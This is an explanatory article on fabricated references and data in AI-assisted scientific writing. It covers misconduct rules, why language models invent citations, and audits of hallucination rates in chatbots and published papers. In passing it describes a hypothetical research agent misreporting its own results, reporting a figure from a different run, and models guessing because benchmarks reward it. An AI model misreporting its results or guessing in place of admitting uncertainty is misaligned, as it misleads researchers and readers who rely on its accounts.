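# Fabricated references, images and data in AI-assisted scientific writing and peer review

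## What fabrication means and how it differs from error

Researchers now routinely use generative AI, software that produces text, images or data on request, to search the literature, draft manuscripts, analyse data and review one another's papers. Some of its false output has ended up in the scientific record, including references to papers nobody wrote, images of cells that never existed and datasets with no measurements behind them. Sometimes a person meant to deceive, but often an author unknowingly passed on false output without checking it.

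Most of the text comes from large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text they are given. Scientists use them in two roles. An AI assistant searches, summarises or extracts from existing literature for a human researcher, and can get other people's findings wrong. A research agent runs analyses or experiments and writes up the results, so it can also misreport its own findings.

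### How a paper enters the record

A new paper often appears first as a preprint, a manuscript that its authors post on a public server before any journal has judged it. When they submit it to a journal, an editor sends it to a few specialists for peer review. The reviewers comment on the manuscript and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. They work mostly from the text, seldom see the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment. In computer science, conferences organize much of the peer review and publish the accepted papers as proceedings.

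If an error is found after publication, the journal can publish a correction. If the error is too serious to correct, or the work was fraudulent, the journal can issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. Journals do both on the assumption that the people named on a manuscript did the work. Paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts in bulk and sell authorship on them, exploit that assumption.

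*Confabulated references in the age of AI*, a commentary on the biomedical literature, describes each reference as a pointer to prior evidence for the new work; a fictitious reference breaks that link. A full reference gives the authors, title, year and place of publication, and sometimes an identifier. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for an article, and a web link containing the code leads to the article's page. A PubMed identifier is the number of an article's entry in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research. These codes make references easier to test than almost anything else in a paper. As Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) write in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, a DOI "either resolves to the correct paper or it does not".

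In practice the test is harder to apply, because one paper can exist as a preprint, a proceedings paper and a journal article, each with its own correct reference. Of the 250 quantum computing papers that Rao and Callison-Burch sampled, 112 had both a journal version and a preprint, so an author who cites the preprint has made no mistake. Many references also lack an identifier. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked the proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing and found that the vast majority of citations had neither a DOI nor a preprint number. Their software had to search six databases for an exact match, and a human typically still had to look up five to ten citations per paper.

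Many of those unmatched references were real. Some cited an older version of a preprint, and some cited a publisher whose papers the databases cover incompletely. A reference is unmatched when an automated check cannot find it in its databases, whether it is invented or merely unindexed. A count of unmatched references can therefore include real ones.

### What counts as misconduct

The US Department of Health and Human Services sets the misconduct rule for research funded by its health agencies, including the National Institutes of Health. Its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026 onward. The rule defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in proposing, carrying out, reporting or reviewing research, so misconduct can occur in a peer review as well as in a paper.

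The official definition of fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification starts with real research but misrepresents it in the record, by manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or by changing or omitting data. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving credit.

A finding of misconduct requires more than a false result. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community, and the person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution or HHS must show that the allegation is more likely true than not. The rule excludes honest error, and whoever decides the case must give due weight to credible evidence of it.

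HHS defines the three states of mind briefly. To act intentionally is to act with the aim of carrying out the act, and to act knowingly is to act with awareness of it. To act recklessly is to propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". Investigators have to infer all this from the outside, and the Office of Research Integrity's *State of Mind Guidance* (2026) ranks it among the hardest questions they face. (The office oversees misconduct cases for HHS.)

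The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends that institutions distinguish honest error from fraud by looking for a pattern across a researcher's papers and grant applications and asking whether the mistake is scientifically plausible. Where there are many allegations, they can check whether most of the errors pushed the data toward the hypothesis. They can also consider whether the researcher took reasonable steps to get the data right.

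Using unchecked AI output falls close to the line between carelessness and recklessness. If an author pastes in ten references from a chatbot unread, knowing that chatbots invent references, the HHS wording seems to fit, because the author is indifferent to a known risk. If the author had no idea that chatbots do this, the wording is harder to apply, because it says the risk must be "known". The National Science Foundation, another large US funder, has broader wording. *Assessing Intent in RM Investigations* (2021), a guide for investigation committees from its Office of Inspector General, describes a reckless person as one who used materials with "a lack of proper caution" or showed indifference to the risk that they were false. Under that wording, not knowing how chatbots behave would be a weaker excuse.

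A second obstacle is the phrase "data or results", since a bibliography is usually neither. The Office of Research Integrity addressed this in guidance on generative AI released on 14 August 2026. According to a summary by the consultancy Ankura, *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI's New AI Guidance*, a made-up citation may fall outside the regulatory definition of fabrication unless the references are themselves part of the research data, as in a literature review. Citing the same nonexistent paper could therefore count as fabrication in a review article but not in the introduction to a laboratory study.

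The word "fabrication" covers more in ordinary usage than in the regulation. People call references fabricated as well as data, and they do so before anyone has established who did what. In this broader sense, fabrication means reporting data, results or sources that never existed, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Research misconduct is a narrower charge because it also requires a culpable state of mind. The broader sense suits machine output better, because a reader can often show that a source does not exist but can rarely show what the person who cited it was thinking.

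### Fabrication without a deceiver

A hallucination is plausible but false content that a language model produces. Unless the model has a search tool and uses it well, it generates references the same way it generates other text, rather than looking them up. References to real and imaginary papers come from the same process and look alike on the page.

Fabrication is officially defined as making something up and then reporting it. Before generative AI, one person normally did both, and someone who invented a measurement and wrote it down almost certainly knew they had done so. With an LLM, the program makes up the reference or number, without intention in any sense that a misconduct committee could use, and a person who may sincerely believe it puts it into a manuscript. A published paper can therefore contain a fabrication even though nobody lied.

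Synthetic data come from a model or simulation rather than from observation. Researchers can use them legitimately, for instance to test a statistical method on cases where they already know the answer. They become fabricated data when a paper presents them as measurements. According to Ankura's summary of the 2026 guidance, undisclosed or inaccurately described use of AI to generate data may raise concerns about fabrication or falsification.

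### Invented, corrupted, misattributed, unsupported

Content in a paper can be false in four ways, and a check that catches one will often miss the others. Four small cases show the differences.

An invented reference cites work that does not exist, such as a 2023 clinical trial that was never run or published. It may look credible because a model can attach real researchers' names and a real journal to a made-up title. Nature (2026) described how a researcher, Cabanac, found a citation to a work he had supposedly written and immediately suspected that AI had hallucinated it. Confirming that a cited work does not exist takes some effort. Bienz and colleagues called a citation "fully mysterious" only if web searches found nothing similar and the cited location either did not exist or held an unrelated paper by other people.

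One cited title was still awkward to classify because it did exist, as an unfinished text with empty figures on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload papers. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the citing paper's submission deadline, but there was no article at the place the citation gave.

If the trial is real but the reference gives the wrong DOI, the reference is corrupted, meaning that it cites a real work but gets details such as the authors, year or DOI wrong. A reader can still find the paper by searching for its title, so the damage is small. A wrong DOI is also poor evidence of AI use, because Bienz and colleagues found incorrect identifiers in proceedings from both 2021, before ChatGPT, and 2025.

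Error and invention can be hard to tell apart. Rao and Callison-Burch asked LLMs with web search to write references for papers that exist. Some entries had a single wrong field, such as a page number. In others the author, title and venue were wrong together, so the entry had in effect been swapped for another. Bienz and colleagues put reworded but still recognisable titles in their own category, and separately counted citations in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong. Anyone who counts "fake references" has to decide whether to include such entries, so two careful people could report quite different totals from the same bibliography.

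Suppose a research agent trains an image classifier five times under different settings. The third run reaches 94% accuracy and the fifth reaches 88%, but the write-up describes the settings of the fifth run and reports 94%. This is a misattributed number, one that was really produced but by a different experiment, metric or run from the one reported. Searching the logs for "94%" would seem to confirm it. To find the error, someone has to trace the figure to its origin, which requires provenance, the record of where a number, image or dataset came from. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Research Records* (2025) sets a similar standard for investigations, in which a reviewer should ideally be able to follow an image or result back to its source data independently. If a person swapped the two figures on purpose, the official term would more naturally be falsification than fabrication,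 because the number itself is real.

Finally, an author writes that a drug lowers blood pressure and cites a real trial in which the drug raised it. This is an unsupported citation, a citation to a real work that does not say what it is cited for. The DOI resolves and the title, authors and year are all correct, so someone has to read the trial to find the problem. Of the four cases, this one may do the most harm to a reader, because the reference looks sound and the claim is the reverse of the evidence.

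### A phantom article from before ChatGPT

Authors cited nonexistent work long before chatbots could generate fake references. The best-known example is "The art of writing a scientific article", attributed to Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton and supposedly published in 2000 in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*.

Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, noticed the reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal because the first author's name resembled that of a former colleague. He could not find the article. An Italian journal had nearly the same name, but it had begun only in 2002, and the reference's volume number, 163, would be strangely high in a field where journals usually publish one volume a year. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format their own. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*,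 Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) counted 398 citations to the made-up article in Web of Science, a large citation index, on 24 October 2017.

Some details vary between accounts. Elsevier later changed the year in its example to 2010, which is the year given in Retraction Watch's news report on the discovery, *The “phantom reference”* (2017). Mindwise's *From how to write to how to cite* reports that the reference also acquired a DOI, which leads only to a "DOI not found" page.

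The citations appeared because conference organisers gave authors a template that ended with sample references, and some authors left the sample in by mistake. Nearly 90% of the citations came from conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier proceedings series. Fewer than 0.5% of the roughly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the mistake, but that was enough to produce hundreds of citations.

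Leftover template text can explain only some of the citations to the phantom reference. Harzing and Kroonenberg looked at the 20 most-cited papers that cited it and could open 12. In three, the reference appeared in the bibliography but not in the text, as would happen if someone forgot to delete it from a template. In eight, the text cited it in support of a specific and quite unrelated statement. The papers they examined cited it for claims about semiconductors, blood pressure and resistance to cancer drugs.

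Harzing suspected that numbered referencing, perhaps together with a software bug, caused these citations. In that style, the text carries only a number, so a leftover entry at the top of the reference list can become the source for whichever sentence cites number one. The phantom reference was indeed first in the list in half of the 12 papers. Her explanation is unproved, but if it is right, these citations are both invented and unsupported even though nobody lied.

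Papers kept citing the phantom reference after it was publicized. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found more than 500 citations in Web of Science. She could read 11 of the 19 journal articles that had cited it in 2018 and 2019, and eight of those again used it to support an unrelated claim. A page at Rutgers University (2020) listed 1,180 citations in November 2020, but that count came from Google Scholar, which indexes far more than Web of Science.

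So peer review and copy-editing were letting nonexistent sources through years before LLMs became popular. But the phantom reference was a single fake that hundreds of authors copied from one template, and anyone who knew the title could find every instance with one search. An LLM can produce a different fake for each manuscript. Bienz and colleagues found no nonexistent works cited in the 2021 proceedings of the four conferences they studied, but found some in all four 2025 proceedings. They could not prove that an LLM had produced any particular one. Once a hallucinated reference is in print, databases such as Google Scholar may pick it up, and a later author can copy it from there in good faith, much as earlier authors copied Van der Geer.

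## Why language models invent references, and how often they do now

### How a model composes a citation

An LLM writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far. The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It generates a bibliography the same way as any other text.

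When a model that can't search the web is asked for a study of sleep loss among nurses, its reference begins with a surname, probably one that often appeared near discussions of sleep or nursing in the training text. That surname makes some co-authors more likely than others. The year and journal will fit the topic, and the title will combine phrases common in the field's titles. A DOI begins with the publisher's prefix, which the model may have learned, but the characters after it often follow no pattern that anyone could infer.

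Language models reproduce references to famous papers well. The training text may contain the same reference thousands of times, so once the model has written the first author's name, it gives nearly all the probability to the correct continuation. For a paper with four citations, it spreads the probability over many plausible alternatives, and small uncertainties about each detail compound. If errors are independent, a model with a 99% chance of getting each of five details right writes the whole reference correctly 95% of the time, but with an 80% chance per detail it does so only 33% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a wrong first author makes wrong co-authors more likely, but references to rarely cited works are still the least accurate.

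In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, all plausible for a computer scientist, and dated them 2002, 2005 and 2007. All the titles and dates were wrong; the dissertation is from 2001.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer fits the model to a huge collection of text so that its probabilities match the patterns in the text. False statements in the text cause some of the errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted this way should still produce certain kinds of error even if every training document is true.

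The proof compares writing with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can write can also judge, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The two error rates are then linked by an inequality:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of statements it misjudges when half are true and half are false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and their actual frequency. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. So a model that cannot tell true statements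 of some kind from false ones will also write false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of misjudging them.

The lower bound on errors is more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. The bound uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

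Kalai and Vempala (2023) opened an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, with the example of nonexistent article titles. A reference is less arbitrary than a birthday, because the topic narrows down the likely authors and journals. But a model still has to reproduce the exact title, volume and pages, which it is unlikely to have learned if the paper appears only once or twice in its training text.

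Even so, hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training, the second stage of training, could move a model toward that behaviour, and developers often use it to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field scores models discourages this behaviour. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten benchmarks they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong.

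If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of naming the right paper earns 0.2 points on average by guessing. Guessing therefore scores better than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points and the same guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on average, so "I don't know" scores better. At 75% confidence, the two choices earn the same on average.

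How strongly this incentive acts on any particular model is harder to know, but one experiment fits it well. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. The models tended to decline when the item was made up and to guess when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that a made-up title usually leaves no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure paper may leave just enough to make a guess worthwhile. A researcher who sees a chatbot correctly reject a fake title could therefore wrongly conclude that its references on an obscure topic are reliable.

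### Rates for models without search

In the best-known early measurement, from 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find all 636 works it cited. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely invented, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026).

In another early test, reported in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) gave chatbots the inclusion criteria of 11 systematic reviews, which try to gather every study on a question that meets stated criteria. They found that 39.6% of GPT-3.5's references were hallucinated, compared with 28.6% of GPT-4's and 91.4% of those from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and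 year were wrong, so these figures may include some badly corrupted references to real papers. Even the real papers were mostly of little use, as only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references matched ones in the original reviews.

Naser's own, much larger audit covers ten models, most of them small and cheap, from seven developers. None was required to search before answering. Each model received the same requests for references in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. Software looked for the 69,557 references they produced in three databases and scored each possible match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and the rest split between authors and year.

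The share without a confirmed match ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser calls these references hallucinated, but they are only unmatched in the sense used earlier, and some are real. The headline rates count a reference as matched only if it scored 80 or more, but when another model searched the web for 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79, it found 71 of them. It also found 8 of 75 references that the software had classed as hallucinated outright. The true rates of invention are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones, but still far too high for the worst models to be safe to use unchecked.

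Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% (Claude Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts. Some of its improvement may come from leaving out references it would otherwise have guessed, which is what Kalai and colleagues would want a model to do.

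The audit also supports the idea that models are least reliable on rare works. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. Naser's pooled rates for the two wordings, 74.1% and 55.0%, are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of about 42%, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

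The same logic suggests a simple filter, which is to keep only references that several models cite. Two models that invent references separately will seldom invent the same one, while a well-known real paper is likely to be in the training text of both. When at least three of the ten models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Repeating the prompt with a single model also helped. Works that it named in at least two runs were real 88.9% of the time. But both filters favour famous papers. The typical verified reference in the audit had hundreds of citations, and for GPT-5-mini the median was over 1,000. The filters would therefore remove many of the recent or obscure studies that someone might be looking for.

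Naser also asked the ten models the same topical questions without requesting references, and their 3,030 answers contained no formal citations. Naser takes this as a sign that the problem comes from prompts and is not intrinsic to the models. That seems too strong, because researchers who want references have to ask for them, and that is when fabricated ones appear.

The wording of a request may still affect how often models invent references. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, under looser or stricter demands for citations. Stricter demands were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such demands, the more common fault was an unsupported claim with no invented source. Thirty-six documents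 is a small sample for four systems, and the finding is an association, but it is plausible because an instruction to cite something makes it harder for a model to leave a reference out, even when it has no reliable source.

### What search changes

A model with web search can copy a reference from a page instead of composing it. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how well GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash do this. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each paper, a structured text record that reference software can read. Their software compared up to nine fields per entry, such as year, pages and DOI, with the published records.

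Across all three models, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. Most of the faults were omissions, at 10.1% of fields. Another 3.5% of fields were partly right, 1.0% belonged to a different work or version, and 1.8% had no traceable source. The test shows that corrupted references remain common when a model can look the paper up. It could not measure how often a model with search would invent a whole work, because every prompt named a real paper.

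Search did not fully make up for gaps in training, because accuracy still depended on how well known a paper was. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%. Gemini 3 Flash still got 83.4% of fields right for recent papers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped to 54.7%, even though it searched almost every time.

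In the remedy they tested, a small program fetches the record from a bibliographic service, and the model revises its draft entry against that record. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of what had been correct. The improvement was smaller when the model searched and revised in one step.

Models can also make up the web links in citations. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, including "deep research" tools that run many searches and write a long report. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the link had probably worked once, and otherwise it had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so this method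 will misjudge some links.

By that test, the share of links that had never existed ranged from 3% to 13%, depending on the system. The two deep research tools had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary models with search, but nearly all of that gap came from Google's tool, which had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's had 3.5%. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, every dead link appeared to be invented, which suggests that they were generating some addresses instead of copying them from search results.

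These errors were easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a program for testing links, the models replaced the links that failed, and the share of dead links fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. The program also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visitors.

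### The 2023 test repeated in 2026

Nearly all these rates were measured on models that better ones have since surpassed. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, asked how long published findings about LLMs stay true, and used Walters and Wilder's result as a case study. They sent the 2023 prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent references, though some models still do. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the case study as showing that the best current models have a fabrication rate at or near zero.

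The case study is part of a project covering 50 widely cited claims about LLMs. For each claim, Queen and Zou ran the same test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to see how much of the original effect remained. They class a claim as expired if a fifth of the effect or less remains. By September 2026, 22 of the 50 had expired, including the one about invented references. Another 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

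A claim can be labelled "expired" while the problem it describes persists. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a claim that began at Walters and Wilder's rate could expire while one reference in nine was still invented. The label also describes a trend across models, and Queen and Zou note that an effect can stay strong in individual models. The direct rerun is stronger evidence that fabrication has declined, since the same prompts that once produced mostly fake references now seldom produce any.

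The claim that chatbots in general invent half their references is therefore out of date. It may still be roughly true of a small or old model without search, and researchers do not always use the newest one. Turner points to a study of student assessment, published in April 2026, that tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Papers drafted with such models will continue to be published for some time, so the rate of invented references in published papers, which is measured separately, may not fall as fast as the rate in the newest models.

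### Real sources that do not support the claim

The February 2026 benchmark *HalluHard* seems at first to contradict all this. With web search, its best system, Claude Opus 4.5, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had a rate of 38.2%. Without search, their rates were 60.0% and 53.8%. Both were among the strongest models available at the time, but their developers have since released stronger ones.

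Most of the difference lies in what the test counts. Walters and Wilder asked whether a cited work exists. Fan and colleagues also ask whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. Their 950 opening questions cover law, medical guidelines, research and coding. Another LLM plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims each time. (Coding answers seldom cite sources, so there the test looks for software packages and functions that do not exist.)

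For the other three subjects, an automated judge picks out claims from each answer, finds the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist, the reference is wrong, or the source does not support the claim. One model, for example, cited a real paper with correct details but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

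For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. They overlap, because one claim can fail in both ways.

| Model | Reference fails | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

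Search removed most of the bad references but left many unsupported citations, partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might have seen only an abstract or a search result when it described a paper's details. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopedic sources while GPT more often retrieved research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between the two.

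The questions are also harder than Walters and Wilder's. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, which models reproduce least accurately. The conversations make the task harder still, because a model's earlier answers become part of the input for its next one. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, and on the tasks that required citations the hallucination rate tended to rise as the conversation went on.

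The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors on that scale could noticeably shift a rate of 30%, but they could hardly account for a rate of 52%.

Newer models have probably improved on this test too. One of the findings that Queen and Zou retested was that models hallucinate in niche subjects. By September 2026 they still did, but less than before.

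## How many published papers cite works that do not exist

An invented reference gets into the literature only if an author copies it from a chatbot and nobody removes it before publication. Invented references are therefore far less common in published papers than in tests of chatbots. They are also harder to count, because a paper may cite 49 real works and one invented work that looks much like the rest.

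### Two ways of counting

Most researchers who count invented references examine them one at a time. Software flags every reference it cannot match to a database, and people then search for the flagged works by hand. The result is a list of specific references in specific papers that anyone can check, but producing it takes a lot of work. For *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged citations from AI and computer security conferences, and found 739 invalid.

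The alternative is to measure how the share of unmatched references changes over time, without deciding whether each reference is real. Some real references have always gone unmatched. Suppose 10 references in 1,000 were unmatched in 2021 and 14 in 1,000 are now. The estimate is then 4 invented references per 1,000, though nobody can tell which 4 of the 14 they are. Subtracting the 2021 rate removes errors that stayed constant, but the estimate will be off if something else changed the unmatched share, for instance if the databases fell behind on new journals.

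*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that flagging citations as nonexistent can go badly wrong without careful checking. İlter reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about LLMs led nowhere, but withdrew the figure in November. The software had read the references from PDF files, where the space after a DOI often disappears, so it joined DOIs to the text that followed and looked up identifiers that did not exist. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers.

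For the new count, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful entries by hand. That left 13 fabricated references out of 9,012 (0.14%). None of those 13 was among the 939 citations in the original 17%.

### The Cornell-led audit

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the rise in unmatched references across four large archives. The Cornell-led team collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. Three of the archives hold preprints: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds the full text of biomedical journal articles, and the team sampled a random 10% of its recent papers.

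Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The search tolerated small differences in spelling and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed unmatched entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the remaining titles again and repeating the search reduced that share to 1.54%. Finally, the software searched Google Scholar for the remaining references. It accepted a reference if there was a clear match or if several papers cited a work with that title.

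That last rule lets some invented references through. The nonexistent article attributed to Van der Geer, which Google Scholar lists with more than a thousand citations, would presumably count as real, and so would a reference that an LLM invented and several authors copied. The software matched only titles, so a real title attached to the wrong authors would also pass.

The unmatched rate was fairly level until late 2022, and Zhao and colleagues used that level as their baseline. These are their estimates of the excess in August 2025:

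| Archive | Excess over baseline | Roughly one reference in | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of 2025, the four archives took in 146,932 invented references that year. The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science.

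The distribution suggests that invented references are spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few junk ones. On arXiv, papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched became 3.6 percentage points more common, while papers with at least half unmatched became only 0.1 points more common. The other archives show the same pattern, although on SSRN the group with at least half unmatched also grew by 2 points. An affected paper thus usually has a mostly real bibliography with a few invented entries, as one would expect if authors accept an LLM's suggestions without looking each one up.

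### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

To study the authors involved, Zhao and colleagues had to work around the fact that their method does not identify the invented references. They compared papers containing unmatched references with others from the same field and period, using the regression

y_i = α + γ_category + δ_t + β·p_t + θ·q_t + ε_i

Here y_i is some trait connected with citation i, such as how many papers the citing author had published. For an unmatched reference from period t, p_t is the probability that an LLM invented it, and q_t = 1 − p_t is the probability that it is an ordinary failed match. Both are zero for a matched reference. Nearly all unmatched references from before LLMs are ordinary failed matches, so they provide an estimate of θ, the difference in y between failed matches and matched references. The later ones then provide an estimate of β, the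 difference associated with invention. The terms γ and δ account for category and date, α is a constant and ε is the error.

Before 2023, last authors whose papers cited invented works had 62% fewer publications than comparable authors on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap had closed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LLMs let inexperienced or careless researchers produce far more papers. Some of the increase may also have happened without LLMs, since people early in their careers tend to publish more each year anyway. Rates of invented citations were also higher for solo authors and small teams, where fewer people could have noticed a strange reference.

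Names in the invented references are 22% less likely than those in real references to match a known researcher. The researchers they do match have on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the people credited in comparable real references, and are somewhat more likely to have male names. An LLM that composes references by predicting likely text would favour names that appear often in its training data. The real references in the same papers also lean toward prominent authors, so LLMs may be shifting credit to them through real citations too.

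### What gets past moderators and journals

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and estimated that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults, since they do not set out to check bibliographies. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references in submissions were in manuscripts that the moderators accepted.

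Journals seem to remove few of the invented references that remain in preprints. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. The share of invented references that survive may be lower, because some unmatched references cite real works that the databases lack, and journals have no reason to remove those.

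A journal's standing offers limited protection against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, rates were markedly lower in the tenth of journals with the highest impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

### The Lancet audit

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had looked for individual fabricated references in biomedical papers. They used the open-access part of PubMed Central from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. This set contained 2,471,758 papers and about 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). They checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier.

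For each of these, their system retrieved the record for the identifier and compared it with the printed reference, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Filters then removed harmless discrepancies, such as abbreviated titles. For the remaining mismatches, the system searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference error if it found the work under another identifier, and classed the reference as fabricated if it found nothing.

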